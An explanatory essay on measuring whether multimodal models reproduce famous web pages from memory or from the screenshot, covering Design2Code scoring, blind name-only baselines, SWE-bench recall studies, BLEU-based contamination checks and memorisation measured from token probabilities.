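# Testing whether AI models rebuild popular websites from memory or from the screenshot

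## What screenshot reconstruction is and what counts as memorisation

Screenshot-to-code is the task of writing code that renders as the web page shown in an image. Today's systems are multimodal models, meaning language models that accept images as well as text. Developers use them to turn mock-ups into working pages. AI laboratories use the task as a benchmark because it requires both reading an image closely and writing correct code.

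A model that produces a good copy of a famous home page may have worked from the screenshot, from traces of the page in its training data, or from both, and the copy can look the same in each case. Telling these cases apart requires being clear about what the usual scores measure and, even more, about what "memorised" means.

### One pass through the task

In screenshot reconstruction, a model receives a screenshot of a web page and a short instruction. The page might be the home page of a small hotel, with a navigation bar, a photograph, a row of cards for the rooms and an address at the bottom. The model writes HTML, which holds the page's text and structure, and CSS, which sets colours, sizes and placement. A browser renders this code, a script takes a screenshot of the result, and the evaluator compares the new screenshot with the original.

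In *Design2Code*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told models to return a single HTML file with all CSS included and no JavaScript, and to attend to the size, text, position and colour of every element. They compared images of the pages rather than the code because many different programs can draw the same page, and a small error in the code can ruin it. A model can therefore get full marks with code that shares almost nothing with the original. It could also, in principle, reproduce most of the original code from memory but score badly because it missed one layout rule.

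### Design2Code and where its pages come from

The resulting benchmark consists of 484 real web pages. Si and colleagues collected about 127,900 pages using the web addresses in the validation split of C4, a large public collection of text that Google researchers filtered from a web crawl. Automatic filters removed duplicates, very long pages, and pages with only text or only images, which left 14,000. Two team members reviewed 7,000 of those by hand and kept 484.

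Design2Code makes each page self-contained by removing scripts, embedded frames and external links. It also replaces photographs and videos with placeholders, so the model often sees a plain blue rectangle instead of a picture. In a sample of 120 pages, the most common kinds were company sites, personal blogs and personal home pages, so most of the pages in Design2Code are probably not famous.

The benchmark's pages come from C4's validation split, which users set aside for checking a model, so anyone who trains on C4 in the ordinary way skips them. But the pages were also on the public web, and a laboratory that runs its own crawl has no particular reason to exclude them. Si and colleagues also released the finished dataset, so later models could have trained on that copy. This doesn't prove that any given model trained on the pages, but the way the benchmark was built doesn't rule it out.

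### What the scores measure

CLIP is a neural network that learned to turn images into lists of numbers by training to match pictures with captions. Images with similar content get similar lists. The CLIP score measures how similar the original page's list is to the copy's. Before scoring, Si and colleagues squash both screenshots into squares and paint over the text, so the score reflects the page's general look and not its wording.

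A copy can have a CLIP score in the high seventies even when most of its text is missing or invented. In the 2024 results, the worst run of Idefics2-8B, a small open model, scored 78.4 on CLIP but only 12.3 out of 100 on block-match, which measures how much of the page's text is in the copy. GPT-4o, the best model in that test, scored 90.4 on CLIP.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, works on pixels. It slides a small window over both images and, at each spot, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern. For a window $x$ in one image and the corresponding window $y$ in the other,

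$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance between the windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fraction stable when the other terms are near zero. The overall score is the average over all windows, and identical images get 1. Design2Code does not use SSIM, but other work on page reconstruction does. Its weaknesses are nearly the reverse of CLIP's: a paragraph that sits a few pixels too low can cost a lot, although no reader would notice, while two pages that are both mostly white agree over most of their area whatever is written on them.

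Design2Code's other four scores are based on blocks, which are pieces of text with their positions on the page. An algorithm pairs blocks in the original with blocks in the copy to make the paired texts as similar as possible overall, and drops pairs that are too different.

- Block-match is the share of the total block area, counted over both pages, that belongs to matched pairs. If the original has four blocks of equal size, and the copy has three of them plus one invented block, the matched area is six out of eight and the score is 0.75.
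- Text similarity is twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by the number of characters in both.
- Position is 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the centres of two paired blocks, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page. A heading that slips down by 15% of the page height scores 0.85.
- Colour compares the colours of the paired text, using a formula (CIEDE2000) that approximates human colour vision.

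The text, position and colour scores are averages over matched blocks only, so a model can do well on them while leaving out much of the page. The open model LLaVA 1.6-7B scored 87.9 on text but 50.4 on block-match.

These scores partly match people's preferences. Si and colleagues asked annotators which of two copies was closer to the original, and a regression on the five scores predicted their answers 79.9% of the time. Position and block-match had the most weight. Text similarity had a negative weight, apparently because people look at the layout before they read the words.

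### Where current models stand

Many newer reports instead use a judge model, which is another multimodal model that looks at the two screenshots and gives a score. The first thing to check about a Design2Code figure is therefore its scale.

*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a project of several universities and Huawei, reports both the average of the five original scores and a judge's score for its own and commercial models. *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University on the model of that name, gives one figure per model.

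| Model | Average of the five scores | Judge model's mark | Figure in Z.ai's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.18 | 70.12 | – |
| PrismaCoder-35B | 91.22 | 67.55 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.70 | 70.90 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.19 | 66.75 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o | 88.23 | 58.48 | – |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | – | – | 94.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | – | 91.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 appears here with three quite different scores on one benchmark. An earlier Z.ai report, *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), defined its Design2Code score as the percentage of pages to which a judge model gives at least 80 points. Z.ai probably kept that rule in 2026. If so, 94.8 means that about 95% of the copies passed, not that they were 95% similar to the originals. *UIBenchKit* (2026) is one attempt to end this confusion, a toolkit that runs 16 models and 5 generation methods through a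 single framework.

The evidence on how far to trust the judges is mixed. *UI2Code^N* (2025) reports that, on the harder version of Design2Code, the judge and human raters agreed for every baseline on which of two models was better. It also reports little noise, with five complete runs of one model on the standard benchmark scoring between 87.7 and 88.6. But Sun and colleagues show a page whose footer overlaps another section and cuts off a button, and a judge that gave one overall mark still gave it 78 out of 100.

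On the original scores, the best model in the table is only four points ahead of GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. (The commercial models listed all date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have come out since.) With gaps this small, a point or two gained from memory would be enough to reorder most of the models in the original-score column.

In Z.ai's figures, GLM-5V-Turbo beats Claude Opus 4.6 by 17.5 points on Design2Code but trails it by 12.5 on Vision2Web, which tests building whole websites from visual designs. Leaked Design2Code pages in the training data could explain this pattern, but so could the scoring rule or Z.ai's training, which included reinforcement learning on turning interface images into code. The scores alone give no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

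### Four things "memorised" can mean

People who say a model has memorised a page may mean that it has stored the page's code. This is verbatim memorisation, the reproduction of training text word for word or nearly so. Evidence for it would be output that matches the site's source in ways the screenshot can't explain, such as a class name invented by a developer, a comment or a tracking number. Researchers can count such overlaps with measures like BLEU, which tallies the short word sequences two texts share. The visual scores can't detect them, for the reason given earlier. The older results are also unlikely to include full copies of a page's code, because the source of a Design2Code page averages 31,216 tokens (word fragments) and Si and colleagues capped the commercial models' answers at 4,096.

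A model may instead have site memory, meaning that it has stored what one particular site looks like but none of its code. This could come from screenshots in news articles, written descriptions, or the many clones of famous sites that people write as a coding exercise. One sign of site memory would be that the model draws a recognisable version of the site when given only its name. Another would be that it follows the real site where the screenshot differs, for example by drawing a button blue, as it has always been on the site, when the screenshot shows it green.

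That second observation is ambiguous on its own, because models also have web-design habits. These are expectations about pages in general, such as "cards in a row have equal width", learned from many sites. A model that evens out a lopsided row on a famous page may be reproducing that page from memory or following a habit. Making the same correction on pages from obscure or invented sites is a sign of habit.

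There is some indirect evidence that habits are at work. Si and colleagues asked annotators whether the original page or GPT-4V's copy was better designed, and the annotators chose the copy in 64% of cases. The researchers guess that the model improves on the original by applying modern design principles. The annotators agreed with one another rather weakly, but a copy that is better designed than the original must differ from the screenshot somewhere. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) measures this kind of effect, which it calls "pattern completion bias".

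Finally, contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. Unlike the rest, it describes the data and not the model's behaviour, so a page can be in the training set and leave no usable trace in the model. Searching the training data is the direct way to find contamination, but outsiders can't do this for closed models. They can look for it indirectly by checking whether the model scores lower on similar pages created after it was trained.

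Contamination and site memory do not always occur together. An unknown plumber's blog in Design2Code may have leaked into training data. A model may also have memorised a famous site's layout in detail even if the site is in no benchmark.

### Remembering and seeing at the same time

It is tempting to treat "the model remembered it" and "the model read it off the image" as rivals. They needn't be. Suppose the model has to settle one detail $d$, such as the colour of a button, given an image $I$ of a site $s$ that it recognises. An ideal guesser would weigh the possibilities by

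$$P(d \mid I, s) \propto P(I \mid d)\,P(d \mid s)$$

The factor $P(I \mid d)$ is how well the pixels fit each possible colour, and $P(d \mid s)$ is how likely each colour was before looking at the image. Prior knowledge hardly matters when the image is sharp, because the pixels rule out all but one answer, but it determines the answer when the type is tiny or blurred. Nobody has shown that multimodal models do exactly this calculation, but the formula shows why a good copy of an unaltered famous page is such poor evidence. Both factors favour the same answer, so the score can't show how much each contributed.

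An experiment by Si and colleagues gives a rough indication of how much knowing a page in advance might help a model rebuild it. They gave models the page's full text along with the screenshot, so the models no longer had to read small type. The block-match score of DeepSeek-VL-7B, which reads text in images poorly, rose from 39.7 to 66.1. GPT-4o's score went from 93.0 to 92.4, but on a set of 80 harder pages it rose from 56.6 to 67.7. The comparison with memory is loose, because text recalled from training is less reliable than text in the prompt. Still, the results suggest that memory should help most when the page is dense or the model reads images poorly, and that strong models may show hardly any benefit on easy pages even if they have memorised them well.

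### Why the difference matters

People mostly use benchmark scores to predict how well a model will do on their own work. Si and colleagues present screenshot reconstruction as a way for people who can't program to build the sites they have in mind. Those sites don't exist yet, so no model can have site memory of them. If a model scores 92 on famous pages and 84 on comparable new ones (invented numbers), someone with a new design should expect 84, rather than the 92 that a leaderboard of famous pages would show.

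The four kinds of memorisation affect that forecast differently. Stored code, site memory and leaked test items all raise the score on old pages but don't directly help on new ones. Web-design habits do carry over to new pages, and they probably help when the design is conventional. They do harm when the design is deliberately unusual, because the model may remove the features the designer wanted. The Snap2Code benchmark's comparison of popular sites with unseen pages is much more useful for detecting inflated scores than for detecting harm from design habits. Correcting a published score for either problem requires a measured gap.

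When someone only wants a copy of a famous page, memory can improve the result. For example, a model trained on the site can fill in a menu item that is blurred in the screenshot. Memory is only a problem if the site has changed its design since the model was trained, because the model may then reproduce the old version.

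## Asking for a site without showing it

The most direct way to test whether a model remembers a site is to ask for a page by name without showing the screenshot. The model's score with no screenshot, or with a blank image instead, is its blind baseline. This score means little by itself, so a proper recall test also needs other conditions and a control.

### Four requests for the same page

The tester sends the model four requests for each site, repeats each one several times, and scores all the results against the same real screenshot.

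1. The site's name and no image, as in "Write a single HTML file that reproduces the home page of YouTube."
2. The site's name and a blank image, usually a plain grey rectangle the size of the screenshot.
3. The screenshot with the name and logo painted over, and no name in the prompt.
4. The full screenshot, with the name in the prompt.

Subtracting the second score from the fourth gives the picture's contribution, because those two requests differ only in the picture. The first two requests give the model the same information about the page, so a difference between their scores comes from the format. Some models refuse to work without an image, and others may stop when they get a blank one. A tester who used only one of these two requests could mistake a refusal for a lack of memory.

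The difference in score between the full screenshot and the painted-over one shows how much it helps the model to be told which site it is. A model can't copy a logo it can't see, so the scores should leave out the painted areas. Painting over part of a page might also disturb the model in other ways, so the tester should do the same to some obscure pages and subtract any drop in score found there. Even then, a difference of zero doesn't rule out memory, because the model may recognise the site without its logo. Google's home page, for example, is recognisable from a search box in the middle of a white screen.

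Name-only scores also contain a lot of guesswork, which is why the test needs invented sites. Suppose (with made-up numbers) that a model's "YouTube" page scores 80 on CLIP against the real one. The tester then asks for the home page of "Vidlora, a video-sharing site", which doesn't exist. The model draws a search bar, a column of links and a grid of thumbnails, and this page scores 74 against the same YouTube screenshot. The evidence for site memory is the difference:

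$$\text{recall} = S(\text{real name}) - S(\text{invented name}) = 80 - 74 = 6$$

Both scores use the real page as the target. The invented name needs a short description because the model can infer the kind of site from "YouTube" but not from "Vidlora". The control can also remove too much. If a model uses YouTube as its template for every video site, it will draw something like YouTube for Vidlora too, and subtracting Vidlora's score will hide real memory of YouTube.

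CLIP gives high scores even to bad copies, so details that nobody could guess from the type of site, such as the order of the footer links, are better evidence that the model remembers the site. The tester should also compare the output with archived versions of the site, because a model that remembers the 2022 design perfectly could score badly against today's.

### Finding the buggy file without the code

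The closest published design comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. Normally the model gets the project's code and must fix the bug. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) withheld the code. They gave the model only the project's name and the bug report, and asked for the path of the file that needed fixing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched a file changed in the real fix. The projects had about 760 Python files on average, so guessing would almost never work.

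They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on this task, and then on three comparison sets.

| Source of the bug reports | Range over ten models | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 76% |
| Other tasks in the full SWE-bench | 57–71% | 69% |
| Mostly newer reports from the same projects | 43–59% | 59% |
| Popular projects outside the benchmark | 46–56% | 55% |

(The paper's text puts the best result outside the benchmark at 53%, but its own chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus. The gap is large either way.)

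Some of the reports mention the file's path, which makes the task easy. When Liang and colleagues excluded reports containing file paths or import statements, o3's score fell to 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects, so the gap didn't shrink.

The outside projects serve roughly the same purpose as the invented site name. They show how far a model gets by reasoning from the report, for example by guessing that an error in a linear model belongs in a folder for linear models. But they include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are among the best-known Python projects, so the models surely know something about how their files are arranged. The 20-point gap therefore measures only the extra advantage on the benchmark's own tasks, which points to contamination, rather than all the memory involved. For websites, comparing benchmark pages with other famous pages would also test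 for contamination. Measuring how much a model remembers about famous sites in general would require invented names.

Liang and colleagues infer that models remember both particular tasks and the benchmark's 12 projects more generally. The evidence for memory of particular tasks is stronger. General familiarity with the 12 projects should also have helped models with newer reports from those projects, but they did about as badly on these as on reports from other projects.

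In a second experiment, models had to rewrite whole functions that had been deleted from the code. In Claude 4 Opus's answers, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the original code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on the newer reports.

Newer models can need even less prompting. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned three models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the fix, including the exact line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced other fixes from short hints. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI published selected examples but no overall rate, so it is unclear how common such recall is. The company has stopped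 reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

### Answering questions about a missing picture

Blind baselines are more common in tests where a model answers questions about images. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gave 22 text-only language models the questions from six such benchmarks. Gemini Pro got 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, compared with 22.1% for random choice. On ScienceQA, 57.2% of the questions were each answered correctly by at least six of eight text-only models.

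Some of these successes have nothing to do with memory. For example, one question contains its own answer, asking for the shape of "the round dirt circle". To separate the possible causes, the researchers compared three scores for each multimodal model: its score with the images ($S_v$), its score without them ($S_{wv}$), and the score of its underlying text-only model ($S_t$).

$$\text{gain} = S_v - S_{wv} \qquad \text{leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

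The gain is a model's score with images minus its score without them. Leakage is the model's score without images minus the score of its text-only base model. If the multimodal model does better than its base when both see only text, it must have learned something during its multimodal training, which could include the test questions. Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, while its text-only base scored 25.7%. Its gain was therefore 1.2 points and its leakage 17.9 points.

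The leakage figure is probably too high, because text-only models often refuse to answer questions about a picture they don't have. Putting two worked examples in the prompt reduced refusals. With those examples, the base model of Sphinx-X-MoE scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. The leakage falls more sharply for GPT-4V on the SEED benchmark, from 18.3 points to 1.6. The examples may also help the base model in other ways, so these lower figures could be too low. A name-only test on websites has the same weakness, because a model that is more willing to draw an unseen page will seem to remember more.

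The same researchers found that two multimodal models, GeminiPro-Vision and CogVLM-Chat, didn't work properly without an image and needed a plain grey one. The researchers then built MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions filtered from 22,401. Text-only models did about as well on it as random guessing.

Blind scores have stayed high since then. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, and the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. That ratio overstates the problem somewhat because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 scored 76% with images and 48% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, which is already 33% of GPT-5.1's score with images.

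They also found that GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy on the two benchmarks where they tried it. A name-only request with a blank image should therefore use the ordinary instructions, without saying that the screenshot is missing, and shouldn't name Design2Code or any other benchmark.

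Asadi and colleagues also showed that a model can score well without seeing the images, even if it hasn't memorised the test. They took a small text-only model that came out about nine months before ReXVQA, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's practice questions with the X-rays removed. On the separate test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. Web-design habits could raise a name-only score in much the same way, and the invented site name is included to detect this.

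Luck is a smaller problem for web pages than for these benchmarks. In the blind control of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning with 522 tasks, a model without the images passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three. Many of those questions have two possible answers. A model is very unlikely to put eight footer links in the right order by chance, so a single detailed match on a web page is much stronger evidence than a single correct answer in a quiz. Repeated runs are still necessary, because a model may recall a page in one run and produce a generic one in the next.

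### What people have tried with websites and paintings

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have systematically asked models for popular websites by name alone and compared the results with the real pages. The closest is *PhishGen* (2026), a security study in which four uncensored language models generated phishing sites. Between 83% and 99% of the valid sites had text matching the brand, but at most 10% had a matching logo. These figures are weak evidence of whether models remember the sites, because a model can write "Amazon" at the top of a page without remembering anything about Amazon's layout.

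The rest of the evidence is informal. *LLM Navigator*, a developer's hackathon project, is a browser in which a language model generates each page from its web address. Given the address of a Twitter account for William Shakespeare, it produces a profile page. The model has to invent the posts, but the layout may well come from its memory of Twitter, so a tester needs to score the two separately.

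Paintings allow a similar test because language models can draw in SVG, a text format that describes pictures as shapes. *Can LLMs Recreate Van Gogh's Starry Night Using Only SVG?* (2025) compares five OpenAI models that relied only on their training. GPT-3.5 drew something like a surprised emoji with yellow dots. GPT-4 drew hills and stars, GPT-4o added the moon and a black streak for the cypress, and GPT-4.1 added the town. GPT-5 included all the main elements and attempted the style.

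The newer models are also better at writing SVG, so these results don't necessarily show that memory steadily improved. GPT-3.5 may have had the cypress in memory but been unable to draw it. The author didn't score the pictures or include an invented painting for comparison. A request for "Windy Night, a Post-Impressionist painting of a village under the stars" might have produced much the same swirls.

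A good drawing doesn't prove that the model has seen the original, either. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), researchers asked language models to write code that draws a named concept, and the models succeeded even with odd combinations such as a "car shaped cake". Many texts mention the moon, the village and the cypress in *The Starry Night*, and written descriptions of a famous website could similarly give a model enough detail for a rough copy. Such a copy would still count as site memory.

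The *LLM UI Challenge* is a website that shows how various models copy popular applications. Each model got a screenshot and a prompt such as "Generate this Microsoft Word interface in HTML, CSS and JavaScript." The other applications were Jira, Spotify, VS Code and Google Sheets. The prompt and the screenshot both identify the application, so a model could produce a good copy from memory or from the screenshot. Running the same prompts without the screenshots would provide the missing blind baseline with little extra work.

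In a well-known failure from December 2025, a developer tried to get Claude to rebuild the 1996 website for the film *Space Jam* and couldn't get a faithful copy, even after supplying a screenshot and the original image files. The page has been online for decades and web developers often mention it, so fame alone doesn't guarantee a good copy. But this was one person's attempt at one page, and it doesn't show whether the model didn't remember the page, remembered it but didn't use that memory, or couldn't place the images accurately. The developer also believed that the original page positioned every element by coordinates, when it used tables, so anyone who relied on that belief to check the output for remembered code would have looked for the wrong thing.

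### When the model can draw the page from its name

A model that can rebuild a site from its name alone remembers the site, but it may not use that memory when it also has a screenshot, since a sharp screenshot already provides most of what it needs. Subtracting the name-only score from the score with the screenshot doesn't settle whether it did. If a model scores 60 from the name alone and 90 with the screenshot, the screenshot added 30 points, but the other 60 could have come from memory or from the screenshot.

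Models sometimes use what they remember during a task. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of the Django software. This is much better evidence that a model uses its memory than a recall test gives, but it is only available when the model writes the memory down.

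In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited famous photographs and asked models whether the results were authentic. To test knowledge apart from its use, they checked in separate prompts whether the model knew the relevant fact, recognised the photograph, and could tell that a replaced face was the wrong one when it saw only the face. When Kimi-K3 passed the face check, it still accepted the whole photograph as authentic in 63.6% of cases.

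Telling models the true event and date didn't help them catch the edits on factual grounds. But all 21 models that Bao and colleagues tested did better when given the same information with a cropped photograph, which no longer had the familiar composition. Since the information hadn't changed, the difference lay in whether the models applied it. A name-only test measures only whether a model has the information. To find out whether a model relies on memory while looking at a web page, a tester needs a page whose screenshot differs from what the model remembers.

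### When the model can't

A failed name-only test is even harder to interpret, because models often store facts they can't produce on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original text that led up to it, and as known if the model could answer several differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% without reasoning first. By reasoning, models could recall 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly.

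Obscure facts were the most likely to be stored but not recalled. In the leading models, storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25. If the same pattern holds for websites, a test that gives only a site's name will work best for the most famous sites and will often fail to detect that a model remembers a moderately famous one.

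The direction of the question also matters. Calderon and colleagues found that models had trouble when a question reversed the order in which the source text introduced two things, but could still pick the right answer from a list just as well. A name-only test may well reverse the order used in training. *Vision-Flan* (2024), a collection of training tasks for multimodal models, includes one in which the model sees a web page and has to name the site, with "www.amazon.com" as a sample answer. A model trained on this task has practised going from the picture to the name, which is the reverse of what a name-only test requires.

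A model may also be able to reproduce what it remembers in one form of output but not another. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters and, separately, to describe them in words. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. They also trained two open models to draw 600 invented people by name. The models drew the faces accurately, but their answers about eye colour or hairstyle were barely better than guesses. HTML is text, so a model might remember what a page looks like and still be unable to write its HTML from the name alone.

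A model whose blind baseline is no better for a real site than for an invented one could still recognise the page from the screenshot and fill in blurred details from memory. A tester who gets a negative result should therefore try several wordings with reasoning switched on, then show the model the page without its name and logo and ask which site it is.

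## Looking for the site's own code in outputs and training data

If a model without web access outputs parts of a site's code that the screenshot doesn't show, such as a developer's class name, it almost certainly learned them in training. Searching for such strings can detect memory of the site in a model that fails the name-only test, but it misses memory that doesn't include the site's code.

### BLEU and the brevity penalty

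The usual measure of overlap is BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2002 to score machine translations. It splits both texts into tokens and checks which short sequences in the output also occur in the reference, which here is the site's own code. Let $p_n$ be the share of the output's $n$-token sequences that have a match. Each sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so a model gains nothing by writing the same tag a thousand times. Then

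$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\ln p_n\right)$$

The exponential is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is the brevity penalty, without which an output of a few correct tags would get full marks. For an output of $c$ tokens and a reference of $r$ tokens,

$$\text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ \exp(1-r/c) & \text{if } c<r\end{cases}$$

BLEU's length penalty rarely matters for translations, which are usually about as long as their references, but a rebuilt web page can be far shorter than the original. With a reference page of 3,107 tokens and an output of 800, the penalty is exp(1 − 3107/800), or about 0.06. If the model copied all 800 tokens word for word from the site, all four shares would be 1, but BLEU would still be only about 0.06, even though the model had reproduced about a quarter of the page.

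Many real pages are longer than that. On a Design2Code page of average length, a copy that was exact but cut off at the commercial models' 4,096-token limit would score about 0.001.

### DesignBench's contamination check

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used BLEU in *DesignBench* to check whether models were copying. The benchmark includes 430 pages to rebuild from screenshots, either in plain HTML or with React, Vue or Angular, which are frameworks for building pages from reusable components. Of these pages, 158 come from the 500 most visited websites, 152 from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 120 from the public dataset WebCode2M. DesignBench therefore has many more famous pages than Design2Code.

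The table gives each model's BLEU score against the original code, next to its CLIP score on the plain HTML pages.

| Model | BLEU | CLIP, plain HTML |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.153 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.134 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4o | 0.132 | 0.768 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.120 | 0.759 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.115 | 0.704 |
| Pixtral-124B | 0.112 | 0.740 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.091 | 0.741 |
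| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.077 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.056 | 0.630 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models write their code from the images rather than copy the original. The scores do rule out widespread copying. If the scores are averages over pages, at most about 15% of Claude's outputs could be complete copies, even if all the others scored zero.

A score of 0.153 doesn't rule out partial copying. Because of the brevity penalty, a model that copied 35% of every page word for word, and wrote nothing else, would get the same score. It isn't known how much shorter the models' outputs were than the originals, but the difference could be large. Xiao and colleagues saved each page with a tool that packs its style sheets into the same file, and such files are often much longer than the code needed to redraw the visible page.

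The check also has no baseline from pages the models can't have seen. Any two developers will write many of the same short sequences of HTML, and a model that reads the headings and menu items off the screenshot will match those too. The table doesn't show whether 0.153 is more overlap than these two causes would produce. The order of the models suggests that reading ability explains at least part of the overlap, because Claude is first on both measures and the two Llama models are last on both. Snap2Code's BLEU scores do allow a comparison with pages the models can't have seen.

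Text matching works particularly badly on popular sites. They often serve minified code, with the spacing removed and names shortened, and many use class names that a build tool generates and may change in the next release. Even if a model had memorized last year's version perfectly, its output might share few long sequences with today's code.

For the GitHub pages, a model is most likely to have seen the project's source code as its developers wrote it, but the benchmark contains the finished page saved from the web. A model that reproduced the project's React component would be copying from its training data, but a comparison with the saved page could easily miss the copying.

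### The same page in different code

BLEU can miss memorized content even when the reference is correct. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for functions that a model reproduces in different words. They gave four open models the name and inputs of a function from the models' training data, along with some of the code before it, and had each model write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on ten sets of inputs and compared the results.

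A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- The two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their BLEU score was below 0.75, the usual threshold for a near-verbatim copy.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model from before that stage of training, didn't produce a function that behaved the same.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions qualified, depending on the model and programming language. Near-verbatim copies that the reference model didn't also produce made up 0.3–1.0%. For the largest model, OLMo-3-32B, BLEU missed 92.2% of the functions that the agent flagged. In one case, the original function hard-coded values for particular cities. The model's version had the same values but a completely different structure, and its BLEU score was only 0.26. The reference model's version matched the original on none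 of the inputs.

These rates are low, but Meeus and colleagues had kept only functions with distinctive logic, most of which appeared in the training data but were not famous. The later models had also trained on other material, so some of their apparent memorization may reflect better programming ability. One reference model wrote near-verbatim matches for 4.3% of the Rust functions before the training stage under study, either because it had already been trained on similar code or because the code was predictable. A raw overlap score on web pages would likewise combine the effects of memorization, programming ability and predictable code.

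The study also suggests how memory of a famous site might appear in code. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in different words had an average of 83 counterparts in the training data with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for other functions. Practice clones of popular sites are counterparts of this kind, so a model trained on fifty YouTube clones may learn what they have in common without learning their exact text.

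Rendering a web page's code is the equivalent of running the function, but the screenshot already shows the model how the page should render, so a tester would have to check things it doesn't show, such as the layout on a phone, the contents of a closed menu or the addresses behind the links. If a model fills YouTube's closed menu with the right entries in the right order, it has probably remembered them, even if every line of its code is new. A model could guess some of this (many sites have an "about" page), so the tester should run the same check on an obscure site of the same kind.

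Another approach compares the structure of the code. In *Memorize or Generalize?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used syntax trees, which record how the parts of a program nest inside one another. They rewrote 226 programming tasks so that the original solutions no longer applied, then checked whether a model's answers were structurally closer to the old solutions or the new ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, similarity was 0.157 to the old solutions and 0.230 to the new. After 50 rounds of training on the original tasks, these rose to 0.605 and 0.275. The model's overall memorisation score, which adds the average drop in accuracy on altered tasks to any structural preference for the old solutions, rose from 0.100 to 0.544.

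Chen and colleagues did the training themselves, so this is good evidence that the measure responds to memorisation. HTML is already a tree of nested elements and would be easy to compare in this way. But a screenshot reveals much of that tree, such as a menu, three columns and a list, so structural similarity would need a baseline from unseen pages as much as BLEU does.

### Measuring stored text from token probabilities

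Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a tester can check it for stored text without waiting for it to write that text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can feed in a real document and calculate how likely the model was to continue it exactly.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models. They took a passage $z$ of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt, and computed the probability that the model would produce the other 50 word for word:

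$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100}\Pr(z_t\mid z_1,\ldots,z_{t-1})$$

They then repeated the calculation every ten characters until the end of the book. A passage counted as extracted if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token (as a geometric mean), which ordinary prose doesn't reach unless the model has memorised it.

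Cooper and colleagues checked the threshold on books published in 2025, after the Llama models' training data ended. In one of them, a novel of about 62,000 passages, every passage scored less than a trillionth of the threshold except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

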